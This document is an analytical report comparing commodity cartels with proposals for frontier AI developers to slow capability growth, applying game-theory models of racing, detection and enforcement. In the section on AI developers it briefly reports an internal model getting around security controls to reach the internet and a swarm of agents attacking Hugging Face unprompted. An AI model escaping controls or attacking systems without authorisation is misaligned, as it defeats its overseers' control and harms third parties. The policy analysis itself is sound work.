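The total coffee quota was fairly flexible. The members' council had to meet five times in the first two months to adjust it, and in March 1965 the members agreed on a partly automatic rule with a target price range of 38 to 44 cents a pound. But each country's share depended on what it had been able to export around 1960, and these shares hardly moved. When drinkers came to prefer mild arabica coffees in the 1980s, the countries that grew them could not sell more to importing members. Exporting members sold their surplus at large discounts to non-members, mostly in eastern Europe and Southeast Asia. The importing members resented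 paying more for the same coffee.

Many growers gained little from the International Coffee Agreement's export quotas. Officials could hand out export rights to friends and allies, and Brazil came to believe that the quotas mainly benefited its own coffee bureaucracy. Brazil had also lost market share to African growers, even though its costs were lower. As the Cold War wound down, the United States no longer saw a need to support Latin American allies through the coffee price. The agreement's members dropped the quotas on 4 July 1989.

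The World Bank also blames Viet Nam's rise as an exporter. Gilbert dates that rise to the early 1990s, after the quotas had gone, though he thinks members may have anticipated it. If he is right, coffee is unusual because the agreement's own members and enforcers gave it up before outsiders could break it. According to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, an association of producing countries tried to organise a scheme to hold back exports in 2000. This time no importing governments policed it, and the producers gave up the next year.

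### A rubber agreement that followed the market

The 1979 natural rubber agreement relied entirely on a buffer stock. Unlike the tin agreement, it had a rule that adjusted its price range to an average of past prices. This kept the manager from defending an outdated floor until the money ran out. But if the market price falls by a third and stays there, a range that follows it down only slows the fall for producers. Producing countries objected to the downward revisions, and Gilbert concludes that they eventually saw too little benefit in continuing. After the Asian financial crisis led to sales from the stock in a weak market, Malaysia gave notice that it would withdraw, followed by Sri Lanka and Thailand. The agreement ended in 1999, a year early.

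Gilbert compared prices before and after five agreements ended. The table shows prices relative to those of other non-fuel commodities, with the last year of intervention set to 100.

| Commodity | First year after | Second year after | Average, sixth to tenth years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | 66 | 56 | 67 |
| Coffee | 64 | 67 | 115 |
| Natural rubber | 103 | 93 | 190 |
| Sugar | 59 | 55 | 123 |
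| Tin | 56 | 51 | 41 |

The price falls probably overstate how far the agreements had raised prices, because coffee exporters and the tin council's creditors were also selling off old stocks. Rubber's price, by contrast, roughly kept up with other commodities even though the rubber agreement's members also sold their stock, so the agreement had probably not been holding the price far above the market level.

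### Texas oil and the law

American oil producers' early attempts at voluntary restraint failed. The Oil Creek Association of 1861 collapsed because its members did not comply, a Pennsylvania association could not enforce its limits in 1870, and another scheme collapsed within weeks in 1872.

Texas's limits on oil production were backed by laws and agreements that covered cheats in Texas, producers in other states and competitors abroad. In the early 1930s, oil from the huge new East Texas field drove the price down. The Texas Railroad Commission, the state agency that regulates oil, responded by limiting how much each field or well could produce, a policy called prorationing. Producers who broke the limits could send the "hot oil" to other states, where Texas had no authority. In 1935 Congress closed this gap with the Connally Hot Oil Act, which made shipping such oil across state lines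 a federal offence. The same year, producing states formed a compact to coordinate their policies. Limits on foreign oil followed in 1959.

From 1960 to 1972, oil had one of the steadiest prices of any traded industrial commodity, according to the World Bank. The Texas output limits don't fully explain this stability, because the seven large companies that dominated oil outside the Soviet Union were also restraining output in the Middle East. The Texas limits ended because demand caught up with capacity, and by 1972 the Texas Railroad Commission was letting most wells produce all they could.

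Texas also had an advantage that coffee and tin producers lacked, because limiting output could benefit its oil producers even if it did not raise the price. Several landowners could drill into the same underground pool, and each had reason to drain it before the neighbours did. Pumping too fast wasted pressure and left oil in the ground that slower pumping would have recovered.

### The diamond channel

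De Beers controlled a sales channel rather than a country's exports. From about 1890, it and its allied sellers bought most of the world's rough diamonds, from its own and other companies' mines, and sold them through a single channel to buyers it had chosen. When demand was weak, it kept stones in its vaults. Buyers who refused the box of diamonds they were offered risked not getting another.

De Beers could also punish one producer without starting a general price war, because diamonds come in many kinds. When Zaire began selling independently in 1981, De Beers sold similar low-grade stones from its stock and drove down their price. Zaire returned to De Beers in 1983. Saudi Arabia could not target a single producer this way in 1986, because its extra oil lowered the price for every exporter, including itself.

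The De Beers system weakened when large producers found other ways to sell. Russian diamonds were sold outside it in the 1990s, the owners of the Argyle mine in Australia left in 1996, and new Canadian mines sold much of their output elsewhere. De Beers was left with a stockpile worth almost $5 billion, and in 2000 it stopped trying to support the whole market.

### What enforcement added

Coffee importers, the Texas commission and De Beers could detect cheating by watching goods pass through a port, a pipeline or a sales office, rather than inferring it from a weak price. This is much easier than inspecting thousands of farms. Turning away an illegal shipment also hurts mainly the producer that sent it, while a price war hurts other producers too.

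The enforcers behind longer-lasting agreements could also deal with outside producers. Governments can block imports, and De Beers could buy outsiders' stones, though this became expensive as outside supply grew. Producers who rely only on promises to each other can do neither. But enforcers can't control every producer. Britain could tax rubber exports from Malaya but not from Sumatra. In the 1930s a tea scheme used the London auction to enforce export quotas, while output grew in China and Japan. Enforcers can also lose interest, as the United States did with coffee.

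### Coverage, enforcement or price?

How much of the market an agreement covers is a poor guide to how long it formally lasts, though it matters more for whether restricting output has any effect. The wheat agreement of 1949 covered only about 20 percent of world production, against an average of about 65 percent for the other post-war agreements, yet it ran until 1971. Its obligations were light. Exporters guaranteed supplies up to a maximum price and importers guaranteed purchases down to a minimum, which was easy to do while the market price stayed between the two. The cocoa agreement of 1972 lasted 21 years without the largest producer or the largest consumer as members, but it had little effect on the price.

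The coffee and tin agreements seem to have raised prices substantially and lasted more than 25 years, even though high prices attract outside producers and encourage members to cheat. The natural rubber agreement ended sooner, without an obviously inflated price.

Enforcement seems to be the main reason some agreements outlasted others. The best evidence comes from comparing schemes for the same good, such as American oil before and after the state intervened, and coffee with and without importers checking certificates. Even these comparisons are rough, because decades separate the schemes and much else had changed. The effects of enforcement and coverage are also hard to separate. Exporters had more reason to join the coffee agreement because importers would refuse uncertified coffee, and importers could do without that coffee because nearly all exporters had joined.

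More cases would help only a little in explaining why some agreements outlasted others. The World Bank lists 22 agreements outside oil from before or during the Second World War, but it attributes the end of four of them to the outbreak of the war, so nobody knows how long those four would otherwise have lasted. Seven more followed the war, but there are at least as many differences in crops, politics and rules as there are agreements, so statistics cannot separate the causes. The oil and diamond cases are hard to compare with the others because Texas regulated companies under its own laws and De Beers owned many of the mines, so neither had to persuade a foreign government to punish its own producers.

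## Frontier AI developers tested against the conditions for lasting restraint

Since September 2026 the heads of the four largest frontier AI developers have said that AI capability should grow more slowly. They have no equivalent of the coffee importers or the Texas commission to hold them to it. By early December they had made public statements, signed a voluntary accord on safety checks and, in a few cases, delayed their own work, but they had not signed any agreement that limits how fast their models improve.

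### From a dropped pledge to calls for a slower pace

The idea that developers could pause together predates these statements. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some work and the other developers would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. Versions of the scheme range in strength from voluntary pauses to pauses required by law.

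Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026. In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the American government to help build a plan for slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were concerned about the pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

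On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive took up the call. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI models had begun to speed up the building of their successors, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. Amodei proposed three steps:

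1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to join a coordinated slowdown and said that each company must ensure its own technology is safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

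*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September. Meta signed, but the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

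OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The same month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

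On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law for frontier developers with five parts:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
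3. Evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Developers may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay that day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

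### Which of these steps slow anything down

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing or pausing the growth of what a developer's most advanced models can do. Only some of the steps taken so far meet that definition.

| Step | Who took it | Effect on the growth of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in favour of a slower pace | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | None by themselves |
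| White House accord | Six companies, including Meta | None, because it covers checks and oversight |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic, with a promise from OpenAI | None directly, but they could verify a limit |
| Holding back releases | OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Astra), Anthropic (new frontier models) | Delays sales, but research can continue |
| Delaying training | OpenAI in September, Anthropic from November to at least January | Slows it while the delay lasts |
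| Waiting 14 days before a new model may help improve later ones | Anthropic | Slows it slightly |

Anthropic calls its steps experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Parekh. It has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if its safety work is not far enough along by January. The extension depends on Anthropic's own progress, not on what its rivals do, so the delay is not part of a bargain with them.

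The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated the total delay if AI became uncontrollable after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures are probably too high, because Häggström assumed that all progress stops during each wait, but researchers could keep working with older models.

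Häggström thinks that a company on course for catastrophe should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait alone. But the same arithmetic helps explain Anthropic's choice. Amodei puts the gap between American developers at a few months and their lead over Chinese developers at six to twelve months. On Häggström's assumptions, a company that waited 84 days would lose roughly its position among American rivals, and one that waited 12 to 18 months would also lose its lead over China.

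### Four willing companies and one that declined

Only a few developers would have to agree. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published in September by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treats Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top four. Adding Meta would make five, but in the repeated-game model, restraint is only slightly harder to sustain with five producers than with four.

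Whether frontier AI developers can talk to each other may matter more than exactly how many there are. In laboratory markets, groups of four sustain restraint only when they can discuss terms. If developers behave the same way, they would need similar discussions, which antitrust law makes risky.

Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that frontier AI developers will form a cartel. The column opens with three rival chief executives who fear that their product might kill people. They hold a call about shutting down for a while, and then the lawyers step in. Hoffman also argues that technology executives seem to be cutthroat competitors by nature, and that Zuckerberg wants no part of such a group. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, called coordination on safety "a very hard problem", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*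 (2026).

The point about temperament seems weak, because the lysine producers were competitors too and still formed a cartel. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four AI developers set aside years of feuds to endorse a slower pace within nine hours. But an endorsement is easy to give, whereas the lysine producers had to settle how much each could sell. The developers have not published a comparable agreement.

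Zuckerberg's refusal is the better evidence for Hoffman's view. If the other four slowed down, Meta would be like the lone outsider in Selten's five-producer market and would gain on all of them. By signing the White House accord, Meta showed that it accepts oversight, but not that it would accept a limit on its pace of development. The small number of developers favours restraint among the four, but Meta's refusal works against it.

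### What rivals and evaluators can see

A developer that has promised to slow down can break that promise in training, in internal use or in releases. Rivals can detect a release at once, because they can try the model themselves. They have no such access to training, and although they may pick up signs from new staff or large purchases of computing power, these don't reveal what a company is training or how well the training is going.

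Internal use is the hardest to observe and probably matters most. A developer could keep its best model unreleased and use it to help develop the next one, which Amodei's waiting period would forbid. Outsiders would see only that the company's next release was better than they expected.

In the commodity model, slow detection alone does little to undermine an agreement. If four equal producers need six months to notice cheating, each still does better by complying at any interest rate below about 169 percent a year. But six months is longer than the usual gap between the leading American AI developers, so a company that trained in secret for that long could be ahead of all its rivals before they responded.

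Outside evaluators could shorten the delay. Amodei wants them to have permanent access to both the training process and finished models, check that a company keeps its commitments, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), a Chinese report on the September statements.

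The first results suggest that evaluators can learn things about a company that its rivals can't. Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, review its internal data and interview its staff. In November they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). They attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. An evaluator who can measure a company's pace could in principle also report that it had exceeded an agreed limit.

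Three problems remain. Anthropic invited its evaluators, and a company can withdraw such an invitation unless a law prevents it. Evaluators also help sustain an agreement between rivals only if those rivals learn the findings, which the companies might not want to share. Shared figures can be false, as some were in the lysine cartel.

The last problem is deciding what counts as a breach. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers research meant to make future models more capable, but allows work on safety and security. Some work could serve both purposes, and the company's own staff would decide how to label it. OPEC's members argued similarly over whether condensate counted towards their quotas. Developers would also need a common measure of capability. Parekh reports that Amodei credited OpenAI with proposing one based on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

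Anthropic said in an earlier report that a global pause would require all the leading developers to take part and a credible way for them to prove that they were doing so, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* supported Anthropic's warning but argued that the company had understated the barriers to control. For now, poor detection of violations works against restraint, but that could change if evaluators worked inside every leading company and reported to all the companies.

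### Outsiders less than a year behind

Chinese developers are the most important outsiders, since no American agreement would bind them. Amodei estimates that they are usually six to twelve months behind, which would limit how much time the Americans can gain by slowing down. The table shows how long the outsiders would take to catch up if they continued at full speed.

| Leaders' pace | With a six-month lead | With a twelve-month lead |
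|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of full speed | 24 months | 48 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| Complete stop | 6 months | 12 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't gain the leaders more time. In every row, when the outsiders catch up, the leaders are behind their original schedule by exactly the length of their lead. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for work on alignment. By his own estimate of the lead, that equals or exceeds the most American developers could gain before Chinese developers caught up.

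However, the outsiders' speed may depend on the leaders, because one way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

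This disagreement affects how long the leaders could slow down before outsiders caught up. If the leaders slowed to half speed and the outsiders, with fewer new models to copy, slowed to three-quarters, a six-month lead would last 24 months, compared with 12 if the outsiders kept their full speed. If the outsiders made most of their progress independently, the first table would be more accurate. Distillation makes it easier for outsiders to get close to the frontier but harder for them to pass it.

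Theft would close the gap faster, because a company that stole a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) would have the model itself. Anthropic gave protecting its next model's weights as one reason for delaying training. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

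Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The strongest of these open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no later agreement can withdraw them. The cost of using a given level of capability also falls quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This doesn't show that training a frontier model has become cheap, but it does mean that an outsider a year behind can offer last year's best performance at a small fraction of last year's price.

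Amodei's answer is to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety. The American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the Americans have a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument supports a short or slight slowdown. Over a longer period, outsiders make restraint harder to sustain, as they did in tin and rubber.

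### Investors and the size of the prize

A patient developer has more to lose from ending cooperation. The main threat to patience here is the chance that one company pulls far ahead. If a model could build its own successor, its owner might improve faster than anyone could follow. Nobody knows how likely that is, but Amodei believes models may soon be able to build their successors without human help. A developer that believes this would expect a shorter future with its rivals, as firms facing the prospect of drastic innovation did in the price-setting model.

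Connor Martin, a former Treasury official interviewed in CFR's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also stresses the influence of the stock market. Both companies were preparing in September to sell shares at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell in the days after the first essay. But Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

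Investors reacted differently in November. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on the 19th, after a sale that raised $81 billion, and had briefly dropped below the offer price of $83. On the day Amodei announced the delay, they rose 15.9 percent to $106.45. This is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may also have considered a six-week delay too short to matter.

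The sale gave Anthropic cash, so it is unlike the indebted OPEC members that overproduced to pay for imports. It is more likely hurrying because it fears losing its position to competitors. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's second essay.

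Amodei argues that competition can also push companies towards caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Although AI companies compete for technical talent, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

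Mowshowitz accepts that the hiring effect exists, but objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race faster by staying at the front. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. His mechanism seems best suited to practices that a company can adopt without falling behind, such as letting in evaluators. It helps less with a long delay, because the company falls further behind with every month that rivals keep working. The size and timing of the prize therefore work against restraint, while the net effect of investor pressure is unknown.

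### What happens if one developer speeds up

Some developers have said in advance that they might relax their safeguards if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed this if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision, and it would have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

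These clauses resemble the sugar refiners' habit of copying open violations of their code. A developer has less to gain from moving first if it expects rivals to follow. The threat to follow is also believable, since speeding up again already serves a company's commercial interest.

Such clauses have gaps as a way to enforce a slower pace, though. OpenAI's applied only when a rival released a dangerous system, so a company could exceed an agreed limit on training for months without triggering it. Retaliation would then take more time, because a developer that had delayed a training run could not produce the model at once. The clauses also permitted a response without requiring one, so a rival could not be sure whether developers would respond.

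Matching a violation also ends restraint for everyone. Private cartels with a compensation scheme had a much lower risk of breaking up, but none of these proposals includes one. A developer that trained too early could in principle compensate by waiting longer before its next run. But its researchers would keep what they had learned in the meantime, and evaluators would have to confirm the wait.

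OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this pledge in arguing that the companies themselves could prevent a race to the bottom. If rivals trusted the promise, they would have less reason to rush the final stages of development. But OpenAI would have to decide whether another company was close enough and careful enough, and a company near the front has a strong motive to decide that no rival qualifies.

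No one knows whether retaliation would deter a developer from breaking a promise to slow down, because the developers have not yet agreed on a limit.

A law could replace retaliation between rivals. Under Amodei's proposals, regulators could stop a single company from training or deploying a model without penalizing the others, much as coffee importers turned away only the shipments without certificates. The White House is considering whether to make its accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An American rule would bind Meta as well as the four companies that support a slower pace, but it would not apply to developers in China, just as Britain's rubber duty did not apply to growers in the Dutch East Indies.

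## Where restraint on AI capability differs from restricting a commodity

A cartel profits at the expense of its buyers, who would be glad to see it fail. Supporters of slower AI development want to prevent accidents and a loss of human control, which would hurt the developers too. Because of this difference, a developer may no longer gain by racing while its rivals hold back. But other differences, such as longer-lasting gains from cheating, make restraint harder for AI than for oil or tin.

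### When shared danger changes the game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. If racing carried no danger, each would earn 10 if both held back and 8 if both raced, because racing is expensive. If only one raced, it would earn 14 and the other would earn 4. Now suppose that any racing, by one or both, carries some chance of a disaster that wipes out both developers' earnings. The tables show average earnings, with A's first.

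With a 10 percent chance of disaster:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 3.6, 12.6 |
| A races | 12.6, 3.6 | 7.2, 7.2 |

With a 40 percent chance of disaster:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 2.4, 8.4 |
| A races | 8.4, 2.4 | 4.8, 4.8 |

At 10 percent, A does better by racing no matter what B does, so this is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 40 percent, A earns 10 by holding back alongside B and only 8.4 by racing alone, so it has no reason to cheat. But if B races, A does better by racing too, because the danger exists either way. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side holds back if it is sure enough that the other will.

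In this example, the dilemma becomes an assurance game when the chance of disaster passes about 29 percent. If racing alone earned 11 instead of 14, that threshold would fall to about 9 percent. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), rivals may copy, steal or rediscover AI capabilities, so the first developer to reach them may not keep the market to itself, which would reduce the payoff from racing alone. Developers may also care about more than earnings. With the original payoffs and a 10 percent chance of disaster, the dilemma becomes an assurance game if each developer would lose more than 26 in a disaster on top of its lost earnings.

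Even in an assurance game, developers need to trust each other. If the risk is 40 percent, developer A should hold back only if it thinks developer B is at least 60 percent likely to do the same. If the risk is 30 percent, A would have to be about 93 percent sure that B will hold back.

The best objection is that developers disagree about the danger. If developer A estimates the risk at 10 percent, it will race whatever developer B does. B will then race too, even if it estimates the risk at 40 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

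Public statements don't reveal which game the developers are in. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). A developer in either game could honestly give that answer, because in both games a joint pause is better for everyone than a joint race. The games differ in whether a developer would still race after its rivals had stopped.

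### How much danger is enough

Early formal models of AI races left little room for assurance. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers choose once how much safety to give up for speed, so they cannot respond to one another. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads development over many rounds and makes safe development slower and more expensive. In its baseline model, the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. A careful developer might therefore outlast a careless rival, which would be impossible if a disaster ruined both.

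Later work questions whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right starting point. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) traces the case for racing to a payoff table in which racing is best whatever the other side does. It argues that this case overestimates the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, one ahead of the other. The leader's advantage may allow it to pause, while the trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

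Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, calculate how dangerous AI must be for restraint to be sustainable. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at top speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does.

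If the risk is the same whenever capability is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a lasting slowdown.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Suppose α is 30 percent a year, β is 20 percent and safety advances at half of top speed. The risk cutoffs are then 5 and 15 percent a year. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow 5 percentage points faster, so they would not give up that growth to avoid a risk below 5 percent. Above 15 percent, even a leader whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

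Between the cutoffs, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that is slightly ahead and expects its rival to keep racing earns about 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing. If it expects the rival to catch up and then slow down too, it does better by slowing down.

This kind of restraint requires the leader to let its rival catch up. That may be acceptable between American companies, but Amodei wants to slow down without losing the lead over China. Players who are behind may also be the hardest to restrain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which two players who always develop safely earn 59 each. Two who always take risks earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so both do worse than if they had developed safely once the risk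 passes about 13 percent. Falling behind still pushed players towards unsafe choices.

Shared danger is the strongest argument that AI developers could sustain restraint where a cartel could not. But nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly risk, so nobody can tell from these models which range the industry is in.

### Capability remains after the cheating stops

An oil producer that exceeds its quota sells the extra barrels only once, whereas an AI developer that trains in secret keeps what it has learned, so it may still be ahead after its rivals respond.

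In the earlier two-producer example, a producer that cheats earns 1,139 for one round and 900 in each later round, and a discount factor of 0.53 is enough to deter it. If cheating also gave it a lasting lead worth 75 per round, it would earn 975 in each later round, and the discount factor needed to deter it would rise to 0.77. If the lead were worth 112.5 or more per round, the producer would never earn less than it had under the agreement, so the threat of ordinary competition would not deter it, however patient it was.

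The danger from AI can also accumulate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an AI model that is ahead of safety remains dangerous during a pause, until safety catches up. If it is very far ahead, the firms prefer to keep racing because the wait would be too long and risky, so restraint is easier to start early. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger comes only from building more advanced technology, so stopping ends it at once. The first assumption is closer to the truth if models that developers already have could cause a disaster later, and the second is closer if they could not.

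Cheating on a limit to AI capability can bring a lasting gain if a more capable model helps its owner pull further ahead. If rivals soon catch up, the gain is temporary, as it is in a cartel.

Because AI capability accumulates, a developer that stops training can keep selling the models it has, whereas an oil exporter that cuts output loses sales immediately. Overall, though, accumulation makes restraint harder, because a developer that cheats by making progress in secret can gain an advantage that later competition does not remove.

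### No market price reveals secret training

When an oil producer secretly sells more than its quota, the extra supply pushes down the public price. That price is a noisy signal of cheating, but all cartel members see it at once. Secretly training an AI model has no such effect until the developer releases the model or uses it commercially.

In one version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long firms can hide new capability before restraint breaks down. They assume that new capability earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay. A firm that races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond. If the agreed pace is half of top speed, a firm that races secretly for six months gets ahead by three months of full-speed work.

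The table applies their formula to the growth rates used above, with profits discounted at 15 percent a year.

| Yearly risk when capability is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which restraint can hold |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | Nearly 6 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to support restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. Without these evaluators, the problem may get worse as trust declines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy.

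However, faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can never restart, and each may suspect that its rival will never stop. They race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but if trust is moderate, they may either stop immediately or never stop. Somewhat faster detection can then prevent an early stop, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. An immediate stop becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough.

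An AI release is in one way a better signal than a commodity price, because it shows what a particular company can do. Rivals may therefore start fewer retaliatory races by mistake, but they may discover real cheating too late.

### Renewed racing brings back the danger

When cartel members punish a cheat with a price war, buyers at least benefit from lower prices. If AI developers punish a cheat by resuming the race to build more capable systems, they expose themselves and the public to the harm they wanted to avoid.

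A more painful punishment should deter cheating more strongly, as long as the cheat expects rivals to carry it out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat to race forever can sustain restraint whenever the risk is below the upper cutoff and joint restraint leaves firms better off than joint racing. Below that cutoff, racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races, so the threat is believable in that sense.

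But the grim trigger leaves out the temptation to forgive, which is greater here than in a cartel. In the two-producer commodity example, returning to the quotas raises each producer's profit by 12.5 percent. In the table with a 10 percent risk, returning to restraint raises each developer's earnings by 39 percent, from 7.2 to 10. A developer that expects its rivals to forgive it has less reason to fear being punished for cheating. At a 40 percent risk, the gain from forgiving is even larger, but punishment matters less because a developer that trusts its rivals has no reason to cheat.

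Retaliation might add little danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most advanced model determines the risk, so a rival that races to catch up with a cheat adds no danger until it passes the cheat. This argument is weak if each additional advanced model could also escape control or fall into the wrong hands. A penalty that stops only the cheat would avoid the problem, but developers cannot impose one by racing.

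### Chips and models as points of control

A new oil producer needs a deposit, and it can buy equipment from many suppliers. A new frontier AI developer needs large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can design and make. Governments that control where those companies sell can slow outsiders, whereas the International Tin Council had no similar way to slow Brazil. The closest parallel among the cartels is the Swiss road builders who refused to sell asphalt to outsiders.

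Outsiders may also depend on the leaders' models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that distillation helps Chinese developers remain "fast followers", and adds that American companies are not working together to stop this. If they did, outsiders might fall further behind, and the leaders could slow down for longer. A high oil price, by contrast, helps outsiders pay for new wells.

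These points of control make restraint easier, but using them may weaken them. Outsiders who cannot buy chips have a stronger reason to make their own, and better methods can reduce the number of chips they need.

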